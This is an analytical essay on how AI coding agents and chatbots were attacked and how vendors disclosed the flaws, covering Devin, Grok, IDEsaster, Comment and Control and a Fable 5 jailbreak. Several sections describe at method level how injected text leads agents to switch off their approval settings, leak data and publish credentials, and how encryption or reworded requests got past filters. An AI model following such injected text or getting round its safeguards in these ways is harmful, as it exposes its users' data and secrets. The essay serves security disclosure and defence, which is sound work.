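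Rehberger demonstrated this on Devin, which Cognition sells as an AI software engineer. Devin had a tool that could open its machine to the public internet so that users could preview websites they were building. Instructions on a web page led Devin to share its files this way and send Rehberger the address. Devin refused at first, but Rehberger got around this. He advised Cognition not to depend on the model's judgement, and to have users approve sensitive actions through a control outside the chat.

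A vendor can't reliably stop a model from following injected text, but it can often block the resulting tool call. For example, Amazon Q Developer ran some commands without asking for approval because AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had classified them as read-only, but one of them could also start other programs. AWS fixed this by requiring approval for that command.

Requiring approval for commands doesn't help if the agent can turn that requirement off. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, injected text could make coding tools from three companies (GitHub Copilot, Amp and Kiro) change their own settings and then run commands without approval.

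### Fixed, refused or unanswered

Rehberger ended his posts with notes on how the vendor had responded. In 13 of the posts, covering eight products, the notes record this:

| Product | Posts | First reported | Position when Rehberger published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | 3 | June and July 2025 | Fixed quickly |
| Cursor | 1 | 30 June 2025 | Fixed, with a CVE identifier |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | 1 | 4 July 2025 | Fixed in 13 days |
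| Kiro (AWS) | 1 | 15 July 2025 | Fixed within three weeks |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1 | 10 June 2025 | Refused the same day |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1 | October 2024 | No answer about a fix |
| Devin (Cognition) | 3 | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer |
| OpenHands (All-Hands AI) | 2 | 13 March 2025 | No fix |

Vendors had fixed the flaws in six posts, refused to act on one, and left six unfixed or unanswered. Those last six involved only three companies.

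Vendors also fixed some of the flaws in the other 15 posts. Anthropic removed the risky commands from Claude Code's pre-approved list, according to daily.dev, and Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw. AWS had already fixed two more flaws in Amazon Q. This brings the total fixed to at least ten of the 28 by the end of August.

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and thought that most of the unfixed flaws could not be fixed without making the tool much less useful. This is plausible for Devin's unrestricted internet access, but it doesn't explain every case. Amp, Devin and OpenHands could all leak data by displaying an image from an attacker's server, because the agent put the stolen data in the image's web address. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* records that Sourcegraph fixed this soon after Rehberger reported it on 14 June. All-Hands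 AI had not fixed it after almost five months, although the remedy Rehberger suggested in *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, loading images only from trusted sites, would have made very little difference to users.

OpenAI's refusal concerned its coding agent, Codex. Users could restrict Codex to a ready-made list of 71 internet domains, but one belonged to a cloud service where anyone can rent a server. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable", according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. The company already warned users about giving Codex internet access, which may be why it saw nothing to fix. Anthropic had closed one of Rehberger's earlier reports for a similar reason, as he recounts in *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025). But users can't tell from a general warning about internet access that the ready-made list is unsafe.

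Users may also hear nothing about a flaw that the vendor has fixed. After fixing Amazon Q, AWS asked Rehberger to delay his post for several weeks so that it could assign a CVE identifier. AWS then decided not to assign one, reasoning that an attacker would first have to compromise the system. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* that he found this reasoning unclear and worried that customers would never learn of the flaw.

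AWS published *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) on 7 October, about seven weeks after his post. It gave the dates of the fixes and told customers which versions to install. It also stated that Kiro's fix requires approval only in Supervised mode, so the fix is partial for anyone who lets Kiro work on its own. AWS listed Kiro version 0.1.42 as affected, even though that version contained the fix.

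### Flaws that passed from supplier to product

Some of the flaws came from the models that vendors had built their products on. Certain characters are invisible on a screen but readable to a model, so an attacker can hide instructions in text that looks harmless. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says that Rehberger had told all the major model developers about this, most of them at least 16 months earlier. Only OpenAI seemed to have dealt with it for everyone who used its models. Companies building on other models had to remove the characters themselves, as Sourcegraph did in Amp. They could do this only if they knew about the problem, and telling the model developers privately did not ensure that these companies would find out.

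Google's coding tool Antigravity inherited flaws from Windsurf, another coding tool, whose code Google had licensed for some $2.4 billion. When Google released Antigravity later in 2025, it still contained flaws that Rehberger had reported privately to Windsurf in May and published in August, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Google started listing the problems publicly after researchers reported them again. Rehberger left the attack texts out of this post and told users which settings to change.

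### The Grok leak

A year after the series, the security company Adversa AI published a flaw in Grok, xAI's chatbot, that xAI had not fixed. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains encrypted instructions, the key, and a request to decrypt them. A filter that scans the page can't read the instructions. Grok decrypts them by running a small program, then treats them as trusted because they are the output of its own program. The instructions make Grok put the user's details into a web address and open it, which sends the details to the attacker. The user sees no warning.

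This is the same chain that Rehberger described, with encryption to get the injected text past the filter. The attack took only the user's prompts from the current conversation, along with the user's name, rough location and subscription tier, although Adversa's title refers to "chat histories". This information can still be very private, as in Adversa's demonstration, where the conversation was about the user's health.

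Adversa reported the leak to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or timetable, and it did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August and published the next day, 78 days after its report and 12 days short of the customary 90. The leak still worked when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to questions for The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

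xAI had received similar reports before. In 2024, Rehberger found that Grok could leak chats through images when people used it in X's iPhone app. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* recalls that the company at first could not reproduce the leak. It eventually closed all his reports as "Informational", so he published them, as Willison (2024) noted at the time.

Adversa also used encrypted text to jailbreak Google's Gemini. Gemini wrote a forbidden answer about how to build an incendiary weapon and encrypted it so that the filter on its replies could not read it. Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, told The Register that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because the programs Gemini runs cannot reach outside websites.

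Adversa did not report the jailbreak to Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The jailbreak's success rate against Gemini still fell sharply between June and August. Adversa could not tell whether Google had improved its filters or changed the model. The Register's report contains no comment from Google.

This is a poor result for a technique that worked on two companies' products. Google's rules did not stop Adversa from sending an informal warning, and Adversa does not mention warning any other developer. A company with a similar agent would have learned of the technique from the news.

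### What publication achieved

Publication is most useful when users can protect themselves from the flaw. Codex users could turn off internet access or write their own list of permitted sites. In *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger advised users to keep sensitive data and important infrastructure away from Devin.

Grok's users had fewer options. Adversa, which sells software for protecting coding agents, mainly advised companies that build or run agents. Its suggestions included keeping untrusted pages away from tools and requiring approval before an agent contacts a new site. An ordinary user could avoid asking Grok to summarise unfamiliar pages, or ask only in a new conversation that contained nothing private.

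The evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors is mixed. All-Hands AI replied to Rehberger on the day he published his first OpenHands post, though he had also emailed the company the day before. AWS named his posts in its bulletin, but it had released the fixes before he published them. In these cases, publication seems to have prompted vendors to reply and issue notices more readily than to fix the flaws.

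A convincing private demonstration can also get a vendor to fix a flaw. In May 2024, OpenAI closed a report that an attacker could plant false memories in ChatGPT, calling the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger sent a working demonstration of data theft in June, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, before he presented it in public. The timeline is in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024).

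There is better evidence that outsiders would have found these flaws anyway. *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a prompt injection that the security company Tenable reported in July 2025. *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) says that the security company HiddenLayer reported on 1 August that Windsurf could leak a secret stored in a project's files, got no response, and published in October. Both companies reported their findings before Rehberger's Windsurf posts appeared in late August. Tenable, HiddenLayer and Rehberger used different routes, but anyone looking for a way to attack Windsurf evidently had several to find. ChatGPT also had other leaks. In November, The Hacker News (2025) described seven flaws and attack techniques that Tenable had found, only some of which OpenAI had addressed.

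A published example can save attackers work. In 2024, Rehberger used text that made Anthropic's Computer Use agent download and run malware. He later reused the same text on OpenHands, changing only the malware, and wrote in Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* that it "just worked". An attacker could have copied the earlier example just as easily, but All-Hands AI could also have used it to test OpenHands first.

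Finders can reduce this risk by leaving out the text of a working attack, but Rehberger did so inconsistently. He printed the full text of the Codex attack even though OpenAI had refused to change anything and users only needed to know that the ready-made list was unsafe. In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he withheld the text but named the domain through which data could escape. An attacker could probably write a new injection more easily than find a domain that ChatGPT trusted, so he had withheld the part that was less useful to an attacker. Adversa also withheld its attack text, but explained the method in enough detail that a skilled reader might be able to rebuild it.

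In *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, Smith reported no use of the Grok attack by criminals. This is only weak evidence that publication was harmless, because any victims would have seen nothing unusual.

### Bargury's alternative

The security researcher Michael Bargury had argued in April 2025 that private reporting was often the wrong approach. His essay on the site mbgsec, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, objects to vendors asking researchers to report each successful injection privately. Despite its title, the essay argues for more openness.

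Bargury's main premise is that prompt injection can't be fixed. If a vendor blocks one injection, people will find another, often on the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" gives users a false sense of security. He also attributes the risk to design choices, because an agent that can do more for its user can do more for an attacker who takes control of it. He argues that users need vivid examples to decide how much of this risk to accept, and that vendors won't hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.

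Bargury would treat injections like malware. Researchers share new malware publicly as soon as possible, usually as a hash, a short code that identifies the file. They don't privately report each new piece to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in their operating systems. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may have made without realising and can correct.

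The Month of AI Bugs supports this distinction. The vendors fixed specific attack routes, such as an image that could carry data out or a command that needed no approval, and private reporting gave them time to do it. Cursor resolved its flaw within a week and released the fix three weeks later, before Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* explained the attack. Reporting every wording that triggered the same flaw would have added little.

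His first premise is too broad, though. OpenAI was able to stop its models from reading invisible instructions, which removed one kind of injection from every product that used them. The comparison with malware is also imperfect, because a hash lets defenders recognise a file without showing anyone how to make it, while a published injection can be copied straight into a web page. A hash of the injection would be safe to share, but it would stop matching as soon as an attacker changed a word.

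Some vendors agree that the risk is partly a trade-off. OpenHands' *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* points out that developers already run unfamiliar installation scripts to be more productive. But developers can weigh a trade-off only if they know about it, which supports Bargury's case for telling them what can go wrong.

The Grok attack involved both kinds of problem. An attacker can encrypt any number of different instructions, so reporting each one to xAI would be pointless. But Grok also let text from a web page control a request that carried the user's private details to an outside site. xAI could have blocked that request or asked the user first. Under Bargury's rule, Adversa was right to report this flaw privately.

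Bargury doesn't say how long a finder should wait if the vendor fails to act. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) reports that Microsoft and the researcher Håkon Måløy twice extended a 90-day disclosure period, to 144 days in total, while working on a flaw that let an AI attack spread through Word documents. All-Hands AI had about as long to fix OpenHands but never gave Rehberger a timetable. An extension is easier to justify when the vendor is visibly working on a fix. xAI gave Adversa no such reason to wait, although waiting another 12 days would have completed the usual 90 days and removed one possible objection to publishing.

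## Coding tools: IDEsaster had 24 CVE identifiers, Comment and Control had none

Cursor's flaw in the Month of AI Bugs received a CVE identifier, while AWS decided not to assign one for Amazon Q. Companies have also been inconsistent about two larger sets of findings. In December 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster, 24 of which had identifiers. In April 2026, Aonan Guan showed that one technique could steal credentials through agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had paid for the reports, but none had assigned an identifier.

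### IDEsaster and the editor underneath

An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program in which developers write, run and test code. Marzouk spent six months examining both IDEs with a built-in AI agent and extensions that add an agent to an existing editor. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that the biggest surprise was that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested".

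The attacks had three steps:

1. The agent reads text that an attacker has planted, and follows it.
2. The agent uses a tool that needs no approval, such as one that edits a file in the project.
3. The edited file sets off an ordinary feature of the editor, which leaks data or runs the attacker's program.

In most of Rehberger's attacks, the agent's own tool call did the damage, but in IDEsaster the tool call can look harmless. For example, many editors read a settings file to learn which program should check the developer's code. If injected text makes the agent change that setting, the editor may run a program the attacker chose. Other features fetch a file from any web address the project mentions, and the address can contain stolen data. These features had existed for years and were reasonably safe while a person decided what went into the files. Marzouk argued that vendors had added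 an agent without reconsidering these features.

Many of the products also share an editor, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro use code from it, and Copilot, Roo Code and Cline can run inside it as extensions. The same attack chain could therefore work in several products even if they used different models.

Each vendor affected by IDEsaster could break the attack chain in its own product by making its agent ask before changing a settings file, or by stopping the editor from fetching unfamiliar addresses. Such changes are released in numbered versions, so they fit the CVE system well. They are only partial fixes, because an attacker may find another editor feature that completes the chain.

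### How Comment and Control worked

GitHub is a website where developers store code and discuss changes to it. People propose changes to a project by opening a pull request and report problems by opening an issue. In a public project, almost anyone can do either. GitHub Actions can respond by running an automated job, and some of these jobs start an AI agent. The job often holds credentials, such as a key for the AI service or a token that lets the agent write to the project.

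Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool put the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) describes how instructions in the title made the agent run commands, collect the job's credentials and publish them in its review as a "security finding". Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to make Google's Gemini CLI Action post its own key in a public comment.

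GitHub's Copilot agent had three extra protections outside the model. It withheld sensitive values from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's changes for credentials, and let it contact only approved sites. The attack got past all three because other programs on the same machine still held the values, the agent encoded them so the scanner didn't recognise them, and GitHub itself was an approved site. Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a person who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only an innocent request.

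The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents needed even less help, because the jobs started automatically. Not every project was exposed, since GitHub by default withholds credentials from jobs that handle a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. But most AI agents need a setting that supplies those credentials, according to VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Guan said that some projects use this setting but didn't say how many.

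Guan called Comment and Control the first public demonstration of a single injection pattern across three major vendors' agents. IDEsaster had covered more vendors four months earlier, so the claim holds only for a narrower category, such as agents that run in GitHub Actions.

### Three reports and three answers

Guan reported the attack to each company separately. *Prompt Injection Threat*, Black & White Path's summary of the research, gives the exact dates.

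| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
| First known reply | Asked whether the attack could steal credentials | Unknown | Closed the report as a known issue |
| Severity | 9.3, then 9.4 out of 10 | Not published | No "significant security risk" |
| Bounty | $100 on 25 November | $1,337 on 20 January | $500 on 4 March |
| Change | Blocked one command and added a warning | Added instructions to the system prompt | Unclear |

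Anthropic took the report seriously from the start, when Guan had shown only that the agent would run a harmless command. After Guan showed that the attack could steal credentials, Anthropic raised the report's severity score and blocked the command the attack had used to read them. Guan objected that another common command could read the same information, and wanted Anthropic to allow only the few tools the agent needed. Guan did not try to fully bypass the new version, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

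Google almost certainly paid a bounty of $1,337. Guan, one of the people Google credited, gives that figure, and SecurityWeek and The Register report the same amount, though The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls it undisclosed. Google's fix was the weakest kind available because it made the model's instructions firmer but left the agent with the same tools. The protection therefore still depends on the model distinguishing instructions from data.

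GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to keep these values away from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but still described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was "actively exploring ways to further restrict". Black & White Path records a fix on 4 March, but GitHub's reply doesn't describe one, so it isn't clear what changed for users.

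One company rated the technique 9.4 out of 10 for severity, while another initially thought it hardly mattered. Some of the gap is reasonable, since the Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue. But the attack had the same result in both products, and a customer who used both could not have compared the two companies' judgements.

### What someone with an old version didn't hear

When Guan published the research on 15 April 2026, none of the companies had issued an advisory or a CVE identifier for it. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes Guan as saying that some users were certainly still running a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable".

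These users had often chosen the old version deliberately. A project can name an exact version of a tool in its GitHub Actions settings, and it then keeps using that version until somebody edits the settings. Security-conscious developers do this so that an attacker who takes over the tool can't add a malicious update to their project. As a result, some of the most careful users were among the least likely to receive the fix.

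Security teams' scanners would not have detected Comment and Control, because they look for catalogued flaws and it had no CVE identifier. A team could have received a clean report about a tool whose own developer had rated the flaw as critical.

Installing the new version would also have solved only part of the problem, because a stolen key would keep working after the update. An attacker could hide the theft by changing the pull request's title back to something ordinary and deleting the agent's comment. Users therefore needed to know when they had been exposed, so that they could check their logs and replace any credentials the agent could reach. Users with automatic updates needed this information too, which weakens the argument that they did not need a notice.

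An advisory needed to list the affected versions and the credentials at risk, and to recommend replacing those credentials and restricting the agent's tools. It could have done this without publishing the attack.

### The companies' reasons for saying little

None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, but Anthropic had told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic intended the tool for pull requests from trusted people, and its documentation recommends that a maintainer approve jobs for every outside contributor. In Anthropic's view, a project that runs the tool on a stranger's text has accepted the risk. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic repeated the warning in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7.

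Anthropic told the public about the general weakness, but it added the warning to its documentation only after Guan's report, and people who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread the page. The warning also did not identify which versions lacked the new block. OpenAI's general warning about internet access in Codex had a similar gap.

An advisory usually tells users to move to a safe version, and GitHub may not have had one. Anthropic and Google could have named a newer version, but calling it fixed would have given users too much confidence. The three companies still had good reason to publish carefully worded advisories, since users could restrict the agent's tools themselves.

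Vendors of similar tools had obtained 24 CVE identifiers for IDEsaster by December. This weakens The Next Web's explanation that the silence was partly due to the lack of an established process for disclosing flaws in AI agents. Cursor's identifier from August 2025 contradicts VentureBeat's statement that nobody had yet issued one for a prompt injection in a coding agent, unless one counts only cases where the official record lists the injection itself as the flaw.

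Anthropic had also issued an identifier in February for a flaw that could be exploited only with injected text. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes a mistake in how Claude Code checked commands that could let it write files outside the user's project without asking. Anthropic noted that users with automatic updates already had the fix and advised everyone else to update. It could have published a similar notice for Guan's first report.

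### Fixes that nobody announced

Some notices were missing even for ordinary programming mistakes, which don't involve the difficulty of classifying a model's behaviour. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two such mistakes in Claude Code's sandbox, which is supposed to stop the tool from contacting sites the user hasn't approved.

In the first flaw, a setting meant to block all outside traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox became generally available. The flaw did get an identifier, CVE-2025-66479, but it was assigned to a software library called sandbox-runtime, not to Claude Code. Guan complained that most Claude Code users don't know this library exists. A scanner that looked up only "Claude Code" could miss the entry and leave users unaware of the flaw.

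The second mistake, present since the sandbox's release, let an attacker disguise a forbidden site's name as an approved one. Guan reported it on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw, put a fix in public source code on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan, however, gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version.

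Anthropic's account fairly answers who found the flaw first, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left the fix out of the release notes and assigned no identifier. Users had relied on a faulty barrier for more than five months, and those deciding whether to update could not tell that the new version repaired it. The correct version number was also in dispute.

A company may prefer a silent fix because an announcement would help attackers target users who haven't updated. That can be sensible for a few days, while automatic updates reach most users. It works poorly when the fix is already in public source code, as it was here. Attackers who read code changes could learn about the flaw from the fix, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag, while ordinary users would hear nothing.

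### Separate reports for one technique

Guan handled Comment and Control as three separate cases of two-party disclosure. The companies used different code and needed different fixes, so no vendor had to wait for another's patch. Guan also avoided the meetings and arguments over dates that slowed the response to Spectre. All three reports had ended in a payment by the time Guan published, 42 days after the last one.

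But handling the cases separately did not protect every vendor equally. Anthropic changed its tool on 25 November, 75 days before Guan reported the Copilot flaw. The change was in public code, and the command it blocked was a substantial clue to the attack. There is no evidence that anyone followed up on the clue. If someone had, GitHub would have faced an attack that Anthropic, its competitor, already knew about.

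The delay has an innocent explanation, since Guan found the pattern in Claude Code first and Copilot took more work to break. A warning to GitHub in October would have been partly a guess, but once the attack had worked on both Claude and Gemini, there was good reason to suspect that Copilot was vulnerable too. Guan could then have sent GitHub a short description of the pattern and followed it with a demonstration later.

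Vendors outside the three cases learned of the attack from the news. Guan thought it probably worked on other agents too, including ones that answer email, handle support tickets or deploy software. A coordinator could have sent the makers of those agents a general warning before publication. It could also have asked the three companies to agree on a severity and publish advisories on the same day. A bug bounty gives a company no reason to do either, because the programme covers only its own products.

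Others soon found similar flaws. Microsoft discovered that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a job's credentials when the agent read untrusted material. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented related attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that one untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise an automated workflow.

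Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged attacked the vendors' own projects with the default settings. This also weakens the argument that users had set up their agents badly. The shared mistake was that one part of a product marked something as safe, and another part later relied on that label while doing something more powerful. For example, an attacker could leave instructions in an OpenAI Codex workspace during one stage, and a later stage with greater privileges would trust them. OpenAI separated the stages.

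Fixing Claude Code took several rounds. Its GitHub Action ran 23 checks for dangerous commands, but Meged found an option that the checks treated as harmless text even though it named a program to run. Anthropic removed the agent's command-line access. Meged then stole credentials using file-reading commands that needed no approval, and found a third route after another fix. This supports Guan's criticism of blocking one command at a time.

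### The identifiers of June 2026

The third route got an identifier. Claude Code normally asks permission before it contacts a website, but Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Injected text could make Claude Code request files from an attacker's page there. Hugging Face publishes download counts, so the attacker could encode stolen data in the pattern of requests and read it from the counts.

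The advisory appeared on 17 June, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), and the catalogue entry followed six days later. CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) lists as affected every version from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163, so users can check whether their copy is vulnerable. The year before, OpenAI had closed Rehberger's report of a similar weakness in Codex's preset list of sites as "Not Applicable".

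The flaw has a severity score of 6.0, or medium. Anthropic had rated Comment and Control 9.4, yet only the less severe flaw has an identifier. It seems to have received one because somebody could identify and remove a specific entry in a list of approved sites.

Google's advisory came out on 24 April, nine days after Guan's research. GitHub's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes two problems. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted settings files in the project, including files a stranger had supplied. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands, so an injection could run commands that weren't on it. Version 0.39.1 fixed both.

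Google warned that the correction would make some automated jobs stop loading their settings, and that others might fail without an error message until their owners changed the configuration. A vendor with many customers may well hesitate to make such a change. A public advisory helps because it tells people why their jobs have stopped working.

Google's GitHub Action downloads the latest Gemini CLI by default, but Google also asked anyone who had chosen a particular version to upgrade and check their settings. Guan had said that Comment and Control lacked such a notice. The database already had a category for GitHub Actions, so the format did not prevent one.

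The CVE record, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (CVE Program, 2026), came two months later. In it, Google gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10 but describes only the malicious settings file, without mentioning prompt injection or the ignored list of commands. Teams that relied on the CVE catalogue had to wait until 24 June to act, and they learned about only one of the two problems that GitHub's advisories had covered in April.

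Neither June record belatedly assigns an identifier to Comment and Control. Google's record credits Meged and Devansh Batham, and Anthropic's concerns a different route. Google's new limit on commands may also make Guan's attack harder, but Google did not link the limit to that attack.

### What deserves an identifier

Guan and GitHub both saw the problem as a consequence of the agent's architecture. Guan wrote that the injection was "not a bug", because an agent that reviews pull requests has to read them. GitHub considered the architecture a reason to treat the report as a known limitation, but Guan thought the agent should never have had such powerful tools and credentials in the same place as a stranger's text, and that users needed to be told.

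Guan's argument fits the CVE programme's rules better. Their definition of a vulnerability covers violations of a security policy, as CERT/CC's does, but also any weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A public comment containing a project's secret key harms confidentiality. The definition does not require a fix to exist, and the rules do not allow an organisation to reject a flaw solely because the technology is AI.

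Anthropic could answer that its policy covered only trusted pull requests, so it had not promised protection against attacks by strangers. That would be more convincing if the warning had come before the report. Anthropic's own rating also makes it hard to argue that nothing was wrong with the product. But the rules leave room for judgement, and the organisation responsible for a product normally decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier. A finder can challenge the decision, but users who haven't been warned may be attacked before the challenge is settled.

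An identifier for the model's general tendency to follow injected text is harder to justify. The list of affected versions would include nearly every language model, with no fixed version to install. Scanners would flag every AI product forever, and their users would soon ignore the warning. An identifier for a more specific behaviour can be easier to justify. For example, OpenAI's models once followed instructions written in invisible characters and later stopped. Testers could check for that behaviour before and after the change, and an identifier would have helped product vendors track it.

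The catalogue of weakness types also covers these flaws, under CWE-1427 (improper neutralisation of input used in a prompt). This entry applies to products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside data from the developer's instructions. Claude Code Security Review fitted this description closely when it put a title written by a stranger directly into its prompt. But the entry describes a kind of mistake and doesn't oblige anyone to assign a CVE identifier. Read literally, it could also cover almost any product that shows a model outside text.

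The most practical choice is to assign the identifier to the flaw in the product's permissions and name prompt injection as the attack method. Anthropic nearly did this for CVE-2026-54316. It wrote in the description that an attacker must be able to add untrusted text, and it listed three weakness classes: an overly permissive allowlist, exposure of sensitive information, and a hidden data channel. It could also have listed CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection. Google listed only improper input validation for CVE-2026-12537.

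Weakness classes matter when one technique affects many vendors. Under the CVE rules, products that share the faulty code share an identifier, but products with separate code get separate ones. Comment and Control would therefore have needed three identifiers, and none would have covered the technique as a whole. A security team could look for the related flaws by weakness class, but a search for CWE-1427 would return neither of the June records.

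## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak report that went to the government

None of the three companies in the Comment and Control case had issued an advisory when Guan published. By contrast, a report two months later about another Anthropic product reached the US government within days, and the government's response cut off all users' access to two models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. One of its main protections is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block anything that appears to help with a cyberattack.

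Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way around these safeguards. According to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone about the problem. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching off both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

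The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

What happened before 12 June is less clear. Kahn could not establish when Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to do either, and says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The directive came three days after the release, whereas Project Zero gives vendors seven days even for flaws that attackers are already using.

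### What Amazon's researchers did

Anthropic privately showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

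A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Moussouris still didn't consider this a real bypass. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence.

Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to people cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, Amazon was mainly worried about such demonstrations. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but these may be the same thing, since a script that checks a patch often has to attempt the attack.

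Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her, which may have made matters worse. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested her involvement helped bring about the controls. The government would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer both sides had accepted in advance.

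Separately from Amazon's findings, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with methods that included disguised characters and fictional stories, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Anthropic told SecurityWeek that these methods only coaxed the model past its own refusals, a common weakness of language models, and did not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic's account of the directive mentions only Amazon's report.

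### How much the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it unlocked only one kind of task. Anthropic also tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.

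These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence of what else the method could do. Anthropic described the flaws as relatively simple, and the same request might lead Fable 5 to much harder ones that other models would miss. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it described used only the flaws in Amazon's report.

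The government published little of its case. According to CNAS, the government said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also writes that officials heard of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one.

The government had reasons to worry. Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Axios reports that officials were also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, notes that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of requests this jailbreak covered, so its account may not contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

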